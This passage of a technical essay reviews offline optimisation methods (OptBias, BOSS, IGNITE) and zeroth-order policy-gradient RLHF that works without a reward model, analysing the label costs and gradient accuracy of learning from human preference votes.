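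Part of OptBias's success may come from where it starts climbing rather than from better slopes. It uses its surrogate to rank the unlabelled designs in the rest of the dataset, then starts from some of the best. The extra information in the artificial functions comes from the Gaussian process's assumptions, so it is only as good as those assumptions. On D'Kitty, the score was 0.956 with a length scale of 2.0 but only 0.871 with 1.5, which is below MATCH-OPT's score, although Fadhel and colleagues call the results stable across settings.

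### Penalising a sensitive surrogate

Two related methods leave the data unchanged and look for surrogates whose outputs change little when their parameters change slightly. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents BOSS, which adds random noise to the parameters and penalises the probability that the surrogate's average output over the dataset changes by more than a threshold. It also trains the noise to be as disruptive as possible within set limits. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents IGNITE, which limits the largest change in that average that any parameter change of length ρ can cause. To first order, this largest change is ρ times the length of the average output's gradient with respect to the parameters.

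Both teams added their penalty to the same eleven existing optimisers. Scores are normalised, and the gains are in hundredths.

| | BOSS | IGNITE |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of optimiser and task | 66 | 44 |
| Improved | 56 | 35 |
| Got worse | 3 | 4 |
| Average gain where it improved | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average gain over all combinations | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The gains are frequent but small, many of them smaller than the variation between runs. A single gain of 30 accounts for a quarter of BOSS's total. In a smaller comparison with two optimisers on four tasks, IGNITE beat penalties on the size of the weights every time, and beat sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss instead of the output, in all but one case.

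These penalties apply to the fitting gradient, not the input gradient that a climber follows. A surrogate can be insensitive to its parameters and still slope the wrong way. For a linear surrogate wᵀx, the average output is wᵀx̄, where x̄ is the average design, and its gradient with respect to w is x̄ for every w. Both penalties are therefore constant, so they are the same for the correct reward y₁ and the faulty y₁ − 50y₂. In a neural network the penalties depend on the weights, and IGNITE reduced the surrogate's sensitivity on newly proposed designs. The reported tests measured final performance and sensitivity to parameters, so it is unknown whether the input gradient also improved.

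### When there are only votes

These design methods assume that someone has measured each design's value. A preference label is only a vote for one of two options, which is a poor substitute for measuring the score gap Δz between them. When the choice is nearly even, measuring Δz to within 0.1 takes about 400 votes on the same pair, but preference datasets typically have one vote per pair.

The gradient-matching loss also loses its novelty. The natural version for a vote that prefers x′ to x is

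−log σ(Δxᵀ ∫₀¹ ∇r_θ(x + tΔx) dt),

and because the integral is r_θ(x′) − r_θ(x), this is just the Bradley-Terry loss. Fadhel and colleagues argue that ordinary surrogates waste effort on matching absolute values, which don't affect where the maximum is. Reward models fitted to comparisons never had that problem, and they still get slopes wrong.

The six-point approximation could still help, since it would penalise a reward model whose slopes between two outputs don't add up to the difference between the scores it gives them. This needs no extra labels, but it does need sensible outputs in between. The average of two photographs is usually a double exposure, far from anything people have compared, and a point halfway between two sentences exists only in an embedding.

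Sorting outputs into rising paths is harder too, because individual votes are noisy and can contradict one another. The artificial functions of OptBias might transfer more easily, since Gaussian processes can be fitted to comparisons. The penalties would need a different target, because the average score includes a constant that comparisons do not determine. Penalising the sensitivity of score differences would be better. For a linear layer, the sensitivity of an advantage is the length of f_j − f̄, which is the denominator of Ono and colleagues' sign-preservation radius.

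A more basic difference is whether new data can be collected during optimisation. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) contrasts optimisation from a fixed dataset with methods that query the true function as they go. Querying is practical when a simulator or an automated laboratory can evaluate the function, but with human preferences every query takes somebody's time.

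### Updates without a reward model

If people are available throughout training, they can judge changes to the policy directly. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this by nudging all of the policy's parameters a small distance μ in a random direction v. The original and the nudged policy each produce an output, and M people say which they prefer. If a share p̂ of them choose the nudged policy's output, the estimated difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). For a policy with d parameters and a direction v of length 1, the estimate of the policy gradient is

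(d/μ) · log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) · v,

averaged over N random directions. The calculation contains no learned reward, so there is no reward model to hack and no drift away from its data.

The price is in labels. Training for T steps takes T·N·M of them. Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a point where the gradient is zero, with an error that shrinks as T, N and M grow. For a fixed episode length, their bound has terms proportional to d/T, d²√(log M)/√M and d^1.5/√N. To bring all three down to δ, T has to grow as d/δ, M roughly as d⁴/δ² and N as d³/δ². The total number of labels then grows roughly as

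d⁸/δ⁵.

The upper bound on the number of labels needed grows about 32-fold when δ is halved and about 256-fold when the number of parameters is doubled, though real problems may be much easier. According to the abstract, the method outperformed PPO and direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy directly to existing comparisons, in simulated environments with random outcomes. But the bound gives no reason to think that training a billion parameters this way with human labels would be practical.

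The method needs several votes per pair because it takes a logarithm. If five people vote on an evenly matched pair, they are unanimous one time in sixteen, and the estimated difference is then infinite unless the method caps it. Choosing the size of the nudge also involves the same trade-off as choosing h. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the method to several cooperating agents, bounds the bias due to a limited number of votes by a quantity proportional to √(log M/M)/μ, where M is the number of votes per pair and μ is the size of the nudge. Halving the nudge therefore takes about four times as many votes per pair to keep the same bound, which matches the 16/h² scaling.

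Over several updates, fitting a reward model takes fewer labels than measuring slopes directly, if the model's features are right. Suppose a policy has ten parameters, and an engineer measures the slope for each by nudging it enough to move the outputs by 0.1. Even without random variation between outputs, this takes 1,600 labels per parameter, or 16,000 for one update, and the next update needs new labels. In the earlier calculation, 20,000 comparisons determined the direction of a linear reward with ten features to within 3°, and the engineer could then use that reward model for every update.

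Later work relaxes some of the method's requirements. Converting votes into reward differences requires knowing the link function, the curve that relates a reward difference to the probability of a choice. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses the case where this function is unknown. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds safety constraints. One of its two algorithms needs a query for every combination of state and action at each iteration, which is 400 queries with 100 states and 4 actions. The other uses random perturbations and can work with fewer queries. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses safety during exploration, and *SP3O* (2026) learns from preferences between segments of behaviour, also without a reward model.

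Direct comparison needs far fewer labels if people only check the direction given by the reward model. An engineer can apply a proposed update to a copy of the policy, sample one response from each version for many prompts, and ask people which is better. If the updated version wins 55% of the time, about 400 labels put that two standard errors above an even split. If it wins 52%, it takes about 2,500. These numbers don't depend on how many parameters the policy has, because the comparison tests only one direction. A single small update will rarely move the win rate that far, so the check is better suited to the combined effect of many updates than to each one separately.
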